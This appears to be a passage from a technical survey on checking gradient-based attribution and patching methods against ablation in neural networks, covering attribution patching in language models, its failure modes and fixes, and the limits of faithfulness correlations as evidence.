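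Researchers who already have ablation scores can check the sizes more directly by reporting the best-fitting k and c alongside r. If k is close to 1 and c is close to 0, the attribution scores need almost no correction. For the map 104, 102, 103, 103, k is 1 and c is −100, which shows that a constant of 100 was added.

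## Checking gradient attributions against ablation inside a network

Researchers want to know which components of a language model produced an answer, but there are too many to ablate one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron counts once per token. At a hundred forward passes a second, ablating them all would take about ten months. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of ablation, and check whether the estimates can replace it by computing their correlation with ablation scores on a sample of components or a few prompts.

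### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is ablation with a baseline taken from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt that differs in some chosen way, records a component's activation there, and puts this value into the run on the original prompt. The later layers then compute the output from the altered activation. Write a for the component's activation on the original prompt, b for the replacement and M for the chosen output. The ablation score is

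Δ = M(with a) − M(with b in place of a).

Attribution patching estimates this number without the extra run:

Δ ≈ (a − b) · ∂M/∂a.

This is the earlier formula for pixels and words, applied to an internal component instead of an input feature. Since a and b are often lists of numbers, the dot means multiplying each difference by its slope and adding the results. Two forward passes give a and b for all components, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. Many papers subtract the original output from the patched one, which reverses the sign of both scores but leaves r unchanged.

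Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter. They rank the components by the size of their estimated effects, then run activation patching from the top of the list down. Underestimating a component's effect is a more serious error than overestimating it, because the component may never be checked, whereas an overestimate wastes one forward pass.

Patching can also go in the other direction, copying activations from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered one to measure how much of the original output this restores. The gradients are then computed on the altered run, which can make the estimate much more or less accurate.

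### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known check of this kind is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* scored features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of directions from a very large set. A penalty keeps most of the directions out of the sum at any one time. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. These features are internal to the model, unlike the pixels and words of the earlier sections. The set used here had about a million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

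The output was the difference between the logits of two possible next words. A feature's attribution score was its activation multiplied by the slope of this output along the feature's direction. Its ablation score came from setting the feature to zero at one token and running the rest of the model.

Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature on two prompts and compared the ablation scores with attribution scores. One prompt quoted John as wanting to be alone and asked how he felt, with "sad" and "happy" as the contrasting answers. The other asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, with "Sacramento" and "Albany" as the contrasting answers. Attribution scores had a correlation of about 0.81 with the ablation scores, compared with only 0.12 for the features' activations.

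On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution scores were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like the steps from the player to the answer. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so anyone looking through the most active features would probably have missed it.

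The gap between 0.81 and 0.12 is good evidence that a feature can be very active without affecting the next word. Activations also cannot be negative, so they do not show which features work against the answer. But two prompts give almost no information about how much the correlation varies between prompts. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked", because other prompts and comparison words gave features that were harder to interpret. All the features came from the middle of the model, so the gradient had only half the layers to pass through, and an estimate for an early layer might be worse. The autoencoder also reconstructed as little as 65 percent of the variance in the activations, and the correlation does not cover whatever the model computes with the rest.

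They present the result as confirming *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), but the agreement there was much weaker. That paper compared the two scores for edges, the connections between components, and found an R² of 0.27, or an r of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the gradient estimates were about twice the measured effects. For one edge with a very high estimate, the researchers moved the activation towards its replacement in small steps. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas the estimate was calculated as if the initial rate of change would continue.

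### Why the estimate fails

**Saturated attention.** An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from every position, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, which is nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose a key has a match score of 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the other one. Patching lowers its attention weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, and multiplying it by the distance of 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.02, which is too small by a factor of about 45. The estimate is much better when patching in the other direction, from −2 to 6. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which gives an estimated change of 0.84, close to the actual 0.88.

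Kramár and colleagues plotted the ranks of true effects in Pythia-12B against the ranks of the estimates. Many of the components ranked far too low by the estimates were keys and queries whose patches caused large changes in attention.

**Curvature further down the network.** A patched activation passes through all the later layers, and their slopes change too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the change in output as

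gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where δ = b − a is the step from the original activation to the replacement and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang show that the second term usually makes up most of the error, and that it depends on the whole path to the output. In three families of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, far worse than leaving them alone.

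Most language models have normalisation layers, which repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size. Suppose one such layer divides an activation with coordinates 3 and 4 by its length, 5. If the output is the first coordinate of the result, it equals 0.6.

| What is set to zero | Ablation score | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Second coordinate | −0.4 | −0.38 |
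| Both | 0.6 | 0 |

The second coordinate affects the output only by making the vector longer, which shrinks the first coordinate when the layer divides by the length. Attribution patching fails most severely in the last row. Shortening the whole vector slightly does not change the output, because the layer divides by the length, so the gradient estimate for removing the vector is exactly zero even though the output depends on it completely.

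A component can raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer that counteracts it, so the two effects partly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the effect through the later layer is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient-based estimate is correct for the direct effect but overestimates the size of the other by 11 percent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true value.

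Kramár and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens. They computed the ratio of direct effect to total effect for three components that attribution patching had badly underestimated. The ratio was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

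### Agreement depends on the model and the component

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found close agreement in one model and almost none in another. They studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They drew 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks, then altered the instruction in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object not in the scene, or deleting the whole instruction. The output was the model's error in predicting the recorded movement.

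They ran attribution patching on the layers of the part of each model that generates movements, and checked a subset of these layers with activation patching:

| Model | Pearson's r | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The most striking errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. In four layers the estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative, down to about −0.35. Leaving these cases out barely changed r, so they are not the main reason r was low. Wulff and Cangelosi also found that the estimates for π0.5 were too small in most layers, especially the early ones, where the signal still has the most layers to cross.

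The difference in correlation may come from how each model reads its instruction. GR00T has separate attention layers for this, while π0.5 shares its attention with the part that processes images and text. However, the models differ in many other ways, and two models are too few to separate the causes. Because r ignores scale, the high value for GR00T does not support Wulff and Cangelosi's conclusion that its estimates have the right size. They also pooled the different alterations, so part of the correlation may come from some alterations having larger effects than others. The result for π0.5 still shows that a check on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

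The error also depends on the type of component. In the small language model Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of about 4 percent for attention heads and 35 percent for neurons patched before their activation function. The median error was 45 percent for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything that the earlier layers have computed at that position, so the step is long and the slope can change more along it. One attention head contributes only a small part of the total, which may be why the estimates for Llama-3.1-70B's attention heads, discussed in the previous section, had such a high Pearson correlation with the measured effects.

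### Direct contributions in reward models

The correlation can also be low because the attribution score does not estimate the ablation score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which score a chatbot's responses to guide its training. Such a model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at its end. Each layer adds its output to this stream, so the score splits into one contribution per component, and Nadaf used these contributions as attribution scores.

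For the ablation scores, he took a pair of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and replaced each component's activation on the preferred response with its activation on the rejected one. He did this for 64 components, an attention part and an MLP (a block of neurons) in each of 32 layers, and ignored the signs of both scores. The Spearman correlations were:

| Quality tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
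|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

Four of the six values are negative, although the paper's caption gives the count as three. Each value comes from a single pair of responses, so it could easily change with a different pair.

The direct contribution measures how much a component itself adds to the final score. Patching also includes the effects of what later layers do with the component's output. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the three largest direct contributions came from the MLPs of the last three layers, with the last one contributing 5.60. The largest patching effect, 30.31, came from the MLP in the first layer, which adds little to the score directly but feeds into every later layer. A negative correlation would be expected if early layers affect the score mostly through later layers, while late layers affect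 it mostly directly.

Nadaf explains the near-zero patching effects of the late layers by redundancy, where other paths compensate when one is changed. Redundancy cannot explain the effect for the last layer, because only a normalisation step and the final sum come after it. The choice of baseline could matter more. If the last layer contributes a similar amount on both responses, exchanging its activations changes little, even if that contribution is large relative to a zero baseline.

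The negative correlations are therefore not evidence against attribution patching, which takes the gradient through all the later layers. They do support Nadaf's advice to use direct contributions for exploring a model and patching for making causal claims.

### Recalculating attention and blocking paths

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, fixes two of the failures. For keys and queries, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example above, this gives the correct drop in attention weight, 0.88, instead of 0.02. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

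To deal with cancellation, AtP* runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient's path through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that produced the −9.99 reveals the direct effect of 10. The averages have no signs, so a researcher should compare them with the absolute values of the ablation scores.

On Pythia-12B, both repairs reduced the number of important components that the estimate missed, and most of the improvement came from recalculating the softmax. As a safeguard against the remaining misses, Kramár and colleagues check the components with the highest estimates, then patch random groups of the others. If patching these groups has little effect, they can put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

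The repaired estimate still assumes constant slopes after the softmax. Zhang and Wang found that the version of AtP* they wrote lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, and that their own correction lowered it to 1.0 percent.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain in Pearson's r. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching, the paper's method.

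The experiment used 100 pairs of prompts built from templates, such as "Then, Tom and Ann went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names, and the output is the difference between the logits of the two names. The experiment compared the methods on eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching came closer to activation patching across these models, with the biggest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

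Relevance patching keeps the difference a − b but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as a replacement model whose forward pass gives the same output and whose backward pass follows different rules. The main rules treat certain quantities as constants:

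- in a normalisation layer, the number that the layer divides by;
- in an attention head, the attention weights;
- in an activation function, the factor by which it multiplies its input.

For gates, where the network multiplies two activations, another rule halves the result so that the same product does not count twice.

In the normalisation example, the rule holds the length of the vector at 5. The first coordinate then gets a score of 0.6, the second gets 0, and the two together get 0.6. The combined score is now correct, but the rule misses the negative effect of the second coordinate, which the plain gradient estimated almost correctly. Treating the attention weights as constants would also give all keys and queries a score of zero, because they influence the output only through these weights. This matters less for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, which Jafari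 and colleagues tested. AtP* is the better choice for keys and queries.

Relevance patching takes as little compute as attribution patching. But because it changes the gradients, its score is no longer a first-order approximation of the ablation score and is not guaranteed to be close to it. The case for it rests on measured correlations between the two scores, which so far come from one simple grammatical task.

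### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang instead add the missing term, ½ δᵀHδ. The full matrix H would be far too large to compute, but they need only its product with δ, which they get by differentiating the gradient again in the direction of δ. This brings the total compute to about three times that of a backward pass.

If the step is too long, one second-order correction is not enough. In the attention example, it raises the estimated drop only from 0.02 to 0.10. Splitting the change from 6 to −2 into five steps, and recomputing the slope and curvature for each, gives 0.92, close to the true drop of 0.88.

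They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing a sentence with a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same task | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, same task | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

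On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, while five steps brought it slightly below the original value. The error on recalled facts stayed high with every method. Even integrated gradients with ten steps, which should come close to the true effect, left an error of 40.6 percent on Gemma-2-2B. Something other than a changing slope may therefore cause much of the error on this task.

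A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate is also a warning sign. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting components for which this ratio exceeds 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this rule caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the components it flagged were that far off. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's ratio was 1.32, so the rule flagged it, and the correction moved it to 12th.

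A correlation over all components would hardly reflect a change like this. Zhang and Wang found that their correction left the overall rank correlations about the same or slightly higher. The gain was mostly near the cut-off between the heads a researcher would keep for further study and those they would drop.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, start from the observation that, on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method needs no second derivatives:

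1. Estimate all the effects with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and run activation patching on a random sample from each group.
3. Find the median error in the sample and add it to every estimate that will remain unmeasured.
4. Spend the remaining time on activation patching for the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 exact measurements in each layer tested, this lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 percent on three tasks, compared with a simpler plan that used the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. The sample must be random because the components with the largest estimates are not typical of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from those components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

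Much of this improvement would not show up in Pearson's r, because adding a constant to all the unmeasured estimates does not change r. Both plans also found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction is of little help to someone who only wants to find those.

The errors also recur from prompt to prompt. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect on one factual question, it tends to underestimate it on the next. Zhang and colleagues measured some heads' effects on calibration prompts and used the average errors to correct the heads' estimated average effects on new prompts, where they measured nothing. This cut the error for factual recall by 75 to 79 percent in two models, but raised it by 52 percent in Qwen2.5-7B on the task with the two names. They suspect that a biased sample caused the increase, because they had taken the calibration measurements mainly where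 the estimates were large.

Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. A circuit is a set of components that researchers propose work together to produce some behaviour. Testing it means patching everything outside the circuit at once, and scores for single components do not capture the interactions that result. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which examines why language models make mistakes with brackets, used this kind of test and accepted a circuit only if it accounted for an average of 90 percent of the correct token's logit while all other components had activations from a corrupted prompt. In the first trials, a version of attribution patching for edges did not produce circuits with reasonable scores, so the researchers selected the attention heads with activation patching, even though it takes more computation.

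## Judging what a high or low correlation shows

Suppose researchers black out random sets of 20 pixels, record the logit for "husky" each time and report an r of 0.9 for an attribution map. This result supports only the claim that, for similar removals with a black baseline and this output, removing sets with larger summed attribution scores tends to lower the logit more. Calling the map faithful, as many papers do, needs more support, because some maps get a high r automatically and some reasonable maps get a low one.

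### When the explanation and the test use the same removals

The easiest way to get a perfect correlation on single features is to use the ablation scores themselves as the attribution map, as Occlusion-1 does. This works for any model and any baseline, however poor.

A method can also remove inputs in the same way as the test without computing the same scores. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares ways to score the columns of a database by their importance to a neural network. Its fidelity test removes columns in the same way as every method in the comparison except Mask Learning, which shuffles values instead. Single-column ablation and the methods based on Shapley values got closely matched fidelity scores, while Mask Learning's scores were very different. Mask Learning may describe the network less well, or its scores may differ only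 because it learned from a different kind of removal, and the fidelity scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Sarpong and Commey point out a similar problem with completeness, the property that attribution scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Some researchers use completeness to test faithfulness, but integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it by design, so they pass this test regardless of what the model does.

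Some researchers optimise explanations for the measure used to judge them. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, combine several maps of one prediction into a weighted average, choosing the weights that minimise infidelity. A low infidelity for the combined map then mainly shows that the optimisation worked, and does not guarantee other good qualities. On four of the five networks they tested, the optimised map changed more under small changes to the input than a plain average of the same maps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps for the insertion and deletion tests, then evaluates them with two kinds of replacement and with a different measure based on the smallest removal that changes the predicted class.

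The charge of circularity has a good answer when people use an attribution score as a faster substitute for ablation, as they do with attribution patching, because they want the score to agree with ablation. That agreement is not automatic, since computing a gradient doesn't involve removing anything. Even training a fast method to imitate ablation is reasonable for this purpose, as long as the test uses inputs that were not in the training data.

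Circularity matters when researchers use r to rank methods with different aims, or as evidence that a map describes the model well in general. In those cases, they should test each map on removals that its method did not use. Testing on new random sets shows whether a map fits only the sets used to build it, but detecting a bias from sharing the test's baseline requires a second baseline.

### The highest correlation that any map can reach

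A map with one score per feature cannot represent interactions between features, so for many models no map reaches an r of 1. The highest possible value depends on the model and on how the researcher chooses which sets of features to ablate.

Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is in the removed set and 0 if it is not, and let D be the ablation score of the set. Any attribution map predicts

P = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_N z_N.

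The ceiling on r follows in three steps:

1. As shown earlier for squared error, rescaling P by the best k and adding the best constant c leaves a mean squared error of Var(D) · (1 − r²).
2. The corrected prediction kP + c is still a constant plus a weighted sum of the zᵢ. Its error therefore cannot be lower than that of the least-squares fit, which is the constant and weights that predict D best. If this fit explains a share R² of the variance, its error is Var(D) · (1 − R²).
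3. So 1 − r² is at least 1 − R², and r is at most √R². Using the least-squares weights as the attribution map gives exactly this value.

For the earlier function with the product x₃x₄, the Shapley map reaches the ceiling when the researcher removes pairs of features. With a constant of 1 added, its predictions are too high by 1 for two pairs and too low by 0.5 for the other four. These errors sum to zero over the three pairs that contain any given feature, which is the condition for a least-squares fit. The fit has an R² of 0.74, so the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.86.

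Gradient times input has an r of 0.59 on the same pairs, which leaves 65 percent of the variance unexplained. The interaction accounts for 26 percent of the variance, which no map could explain, and only the remaining 39 percent is due to errors in the map. Comparing 0.59 with 1 instead of 0.86 would make the map look worse than it is.

The ceiling on r depends on which sets of features are ablated. For single features it is always 1, since each feature's attribution score can equal its ablation score. For sets of three in this example it is also 1, because there are four sets and four attribution scores to adjust. The map that reaches this ceiling is 5, 3, 1, 1, which has an r of only 0.43 on single features. Over all 16 sets the ceiling is 0.96.

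The sets of three also show how a researcher could overestimate the ceiling. If the researcher draws only 100 random sets from a photograph with thousands of pixels, some map will almost always fit the results perfectly. Estimating the ceiling usually takes many more sets than features, and the researcher should measure the fit on sets that weren't used to fit the map. This is practical with a few dozen patches or sentences, but usually not with single pixels.

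### Ceilings in real models

In language models, interactions between words lower the highest correlation that per-word scores can reach. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that give one score per word assign positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination. Masking "never" alone turns the classifier's judgement from positive to negative.

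In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how much such combinations matter. They masked random parts of film reviews, question-answering texts and captioned images, and recorded the model's output each time. They fitted an additive map to these results with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many small scores to zero. They also fitted a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions, and tested both on 1,000 new masks per input. With more masks for fitting, the additive map's R² levelled off while that of the trees kept improving. Across the datasets, the trees' fit was about 15 to 25 percent better.

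R² should stop rising with more data when it is near a ceiling. LASSO shrinks its scores, so the true ceiling may be slightly higher than these results suggest. Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP had a negative R² in earlier tests. Its r need not have been negative, because errors of scale and shift lower their R² but don't affect r.

In another experiment, they treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features, set random groups of heads to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on questions about US history. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the variation in the last layers than in the first. An attribution method's r would therefore have a lower ceiling in the last layers. If its r were lower there, a researcher who ignored the ceiling might wrongly conclude that the method works less well in deep layers.

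The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn explanations of tabular models into one curve per feature, add up the curves and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. They compared this measure with the faithfulness correlation, which they computed by removing random sets of 30 percent of the features. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.63 when all datasets and models were pooled, but an average of 0.45 when only the four explanation methods for one model on one dataset were ranked. Part of the pooled agreement may come from the models, since every method can score well on both measures more easily when the model is nearly additive.

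Selbæk and Hammer also calculate a limit on the share of a model's variance that a sum of separate curves can explain. They prove that partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction at each value of one feature while the others vary as in the data, reach this limit if the features are independent. On real datasets, where features depend on each other, 48 percent of the results for other methods exceeded the supposed limit. The ceiling on r avoids this problem if the researcher fits the map directly to the ablation scores, because the least-squares argument does not require independent features.

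### When one feature can stand in for another

A map can also have an r far below the ceiling and still be defensible. Take

f(x) = 4 · max(x₁, x₂) + x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 5. As in the earlier example of a model that outputs the larger of two features, removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone changes nothing. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 1. The single-feature ablation scores are therefore 0, 0 and 1.

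The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1. They divide the 4 points from the maximum equally between the two features that can supply it. On single features, the Shapley map has an r of −1, the worst possible value. With other sets, the result changes completely:

| Sets removed | r, single-feature ablation scores as the map | r, Shapley values | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
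| Pairs | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 8 sets | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both maps are calculated correctly. The map 0, 0, 1 correctly shows that deleting either feature 1 or feature 2 alone wouldn't change the output. But a reader might wrongly conclude that both can be deleted together, which would lower the output from 5 to 1. The map 2, 2, 1 correctly shows that most of the output depends on the first two features, but it overstates the effect of deleting just one of them, which is zero.

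This kind of redundancy is common in text. In the prompt with twelve news items, only one gave the colour of the coating. If a second had given it, deleting either one might have had little effect, so both could have received ablation scores near zero. An explanation that pointed to both would then have a low r, though a reader who wanted to know where the answer came from would find it more useful than one that pointed to neither.

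A very low r from ablating single features is therefore a reason to ablate some pairs of features before rejecting the map. If the features with high attribution scores have large effects when ablated together but not separately, redundancy is the likely cause of the low r. If they have little effect even when ablated together, the map is probably wrong.

### What an explanation claims

The two maps of the maximum are answers to different questions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this issue applies to faithfulness in general. Judging whether an explanation is accurate requires a definite claim to check, and a list of attribution scores does not include one.

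A measure of faithfulness can be divided into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. Of eight existing measures described in this way, only the faithfulness correlation combines its results with a correlation. The other seven take averages.

To show that such choices matter, they construct a model with four features and three attribution maps. Besides infidelity, they use two measures that look only at the two highest-scoring features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those two remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed, so higher is better. The single-feature ablation scores are 12, 3, 2 and 1, and the last column adds r for these scores:

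| Attribution map | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | r, single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | −0.10 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | −0.36 |

Each of Shanklin and colleagues' three measures ranks a different map first, and the map with the best comprehensiveness has the lowest r. They conclude that the measures test different claims rather than imprecisely estimating one quantity. A researcher therefore has to justify the choice of measure by what people will use the explanation for.

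*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction. In the tests with a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the features), the SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but −0.05 with their signed values. The probe's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed values. SHAP therefore helped somewhat in finding features that matter, but not in predicting which way they push the output.

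### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to credit refusals, which lenders in the United States must explain by law. The lender must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these have to reflect the factors its model actually used. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

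This turns out to be the same as choosing the reasons by a correlation. For a notice that names a fixed number of factors:

1. Replace a random set of the applicant's factors with the reference values and record how far the log-odds of default fall. (Log-odds are the model's raw score, and a higher score counts against the applicant.)
2. Record what share of the factors named in the notice are in the set.
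3. Compute Pearson's r between the two numbers over all sets except the empty and the complete one, giving a set of d out of m factors a weight proportional to 1 / [C(m, d) · d · (m − d)], where C(m, d) is the number of sets of that size.

Ranking notices by this r gives the same order as ranking them by the average Shapley value of the named factors. This is because a factor's Shapley value equals the weighted average fall in log-odds over the sets that contain it, apart from two constants that are the same for every factor. Converting this average into a correlation subtracts and divides by amounts that are the same for every notice of equal length.

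The lender's method therefore already includes a version of the faithfulness correlation, so a high value on that version could not be independent evidence that the notice is accurate.

Whether the ranking suits the notice's purpose is a separate question. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments independently raise them by 3, and recent credit applications by 2.5.

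| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Its weighted r is 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a notice naming the other two factors. But changing either of those other factors alone would help the applicant more. For single factors, the ordinary correlation between attribution and ablation scores is −0.75. The notice would also give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for mistakes.

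One purpose of these notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications, which favours measuring the effects of single changes. But if a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, as in the function with the maximum, an applicant with two bad factors gains nothing by fixing one, and single changes give neither factor any credit. Dividing the joint effect also avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule for choosing between these methods, but they argue that the purpose of the notice favours a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short. The bank's illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each variable.

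A developer could abuse their approach by computing several measures and then describing a use that suits whichever one gives the best result. Stating the use and the measure before seeing any results would make this harder.

### Testing measures against a known answer

Other researchers think the choice between measures can be settled empirically, by building a model whose relevant features are known and checking which measure ranks the maps that identify those features highest.

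Designing the data is not enough to establish which features a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edges. It reached 100 percent accuracy, but further tests showed that it ignored the centre. An attribution map that correctly left out the central objects would have looked wrong when judged against the design of the data.

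They therefore set the weights of a network by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it identifies the most common colour in an image by counting the pixels of each colour. Every coloured patch is relevant, and pixels of competing colours count against the predicted one. The researchers ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched these known contributions, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three tests based on removal. They repeated the comparison with a version of the network that behaves unpredictably when it encounters a colour outside its design, as a trained network might. The Spearman correlations with the true ranking were:

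| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-n, the only one of the three tests that uses r, came closest to the true ranking both times. This is some of the best evidence that r is related to a map's accuracy, but the conditions were favourable. The network's logits are simple pixel counts with no interactions between pixels, so the highest possible r should be close to 1 if the output is a logit. The result doesn't show that r would do as well on a network with many interactions or redundant features.

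In this controlled setting, the result also depended on which claim the researchers tested. DeepSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values in neural networks, passed their accuracy threshold when they ignored the signs of its scores but failed when they evaluated positive and negative contributions separately.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) returned to trained networks but designed the images more carefully. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and gave all six classes the same mix of backgrounds, so that networks could not use the background to tell the classes apart. Four networks reached about 99 percent accuracy. The researchers treated the shape's pixels as the true map and measured how closely the maps from ten attribution methods matched it. They then checked which evaluation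 measures agreed with these results.

Their own measure, ARCC, agreed best. It combines the ROAD removal test with a check on the map's stability and a penalty for highlighting a large area. Average Drop agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and records how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. They did not review the correlation with ablation scores, so the benchmark does not directly test r.

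High accuracy does not establish the true map either. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a network may recognise a square by its corners alone. An accurate map of that network would show only the corners and would score lower for missing the rest. The shapes also cover a small part of each image, which may favour a measure like ARCC that penalises large highlighted areas.

In a second comparison, Domeniconi and colleagues found that ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. But one component of the FunnyBirds score is itself a correlation between the importance of each part and the change in output when that part is removed. Using this score to judge the correlation with ablation scores would be partly circular.

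Selbæk and Hammer test measures without a true map by damaging explanations on purpose. A working measure should give the damaged explanation a worse score than the original. Infidelity failed to penalise explanations with shuffled values, and two measures of simplicity gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. They do not list the faithfulness correlation among the failures.

Tests like these can expose a measure that is easy to fool or that breaks down on unfamiliar inputs. They cannot show which claim an explanation should make, even for a model that people understand completely. For example, someone building a benchmark from the formula 4 · max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ must still choose which map to call correct. Single-feature ablation would give the correct map an r of −1 if they chose 2, 2, 1, but an r of 1 if they chose 0, 0, 1.

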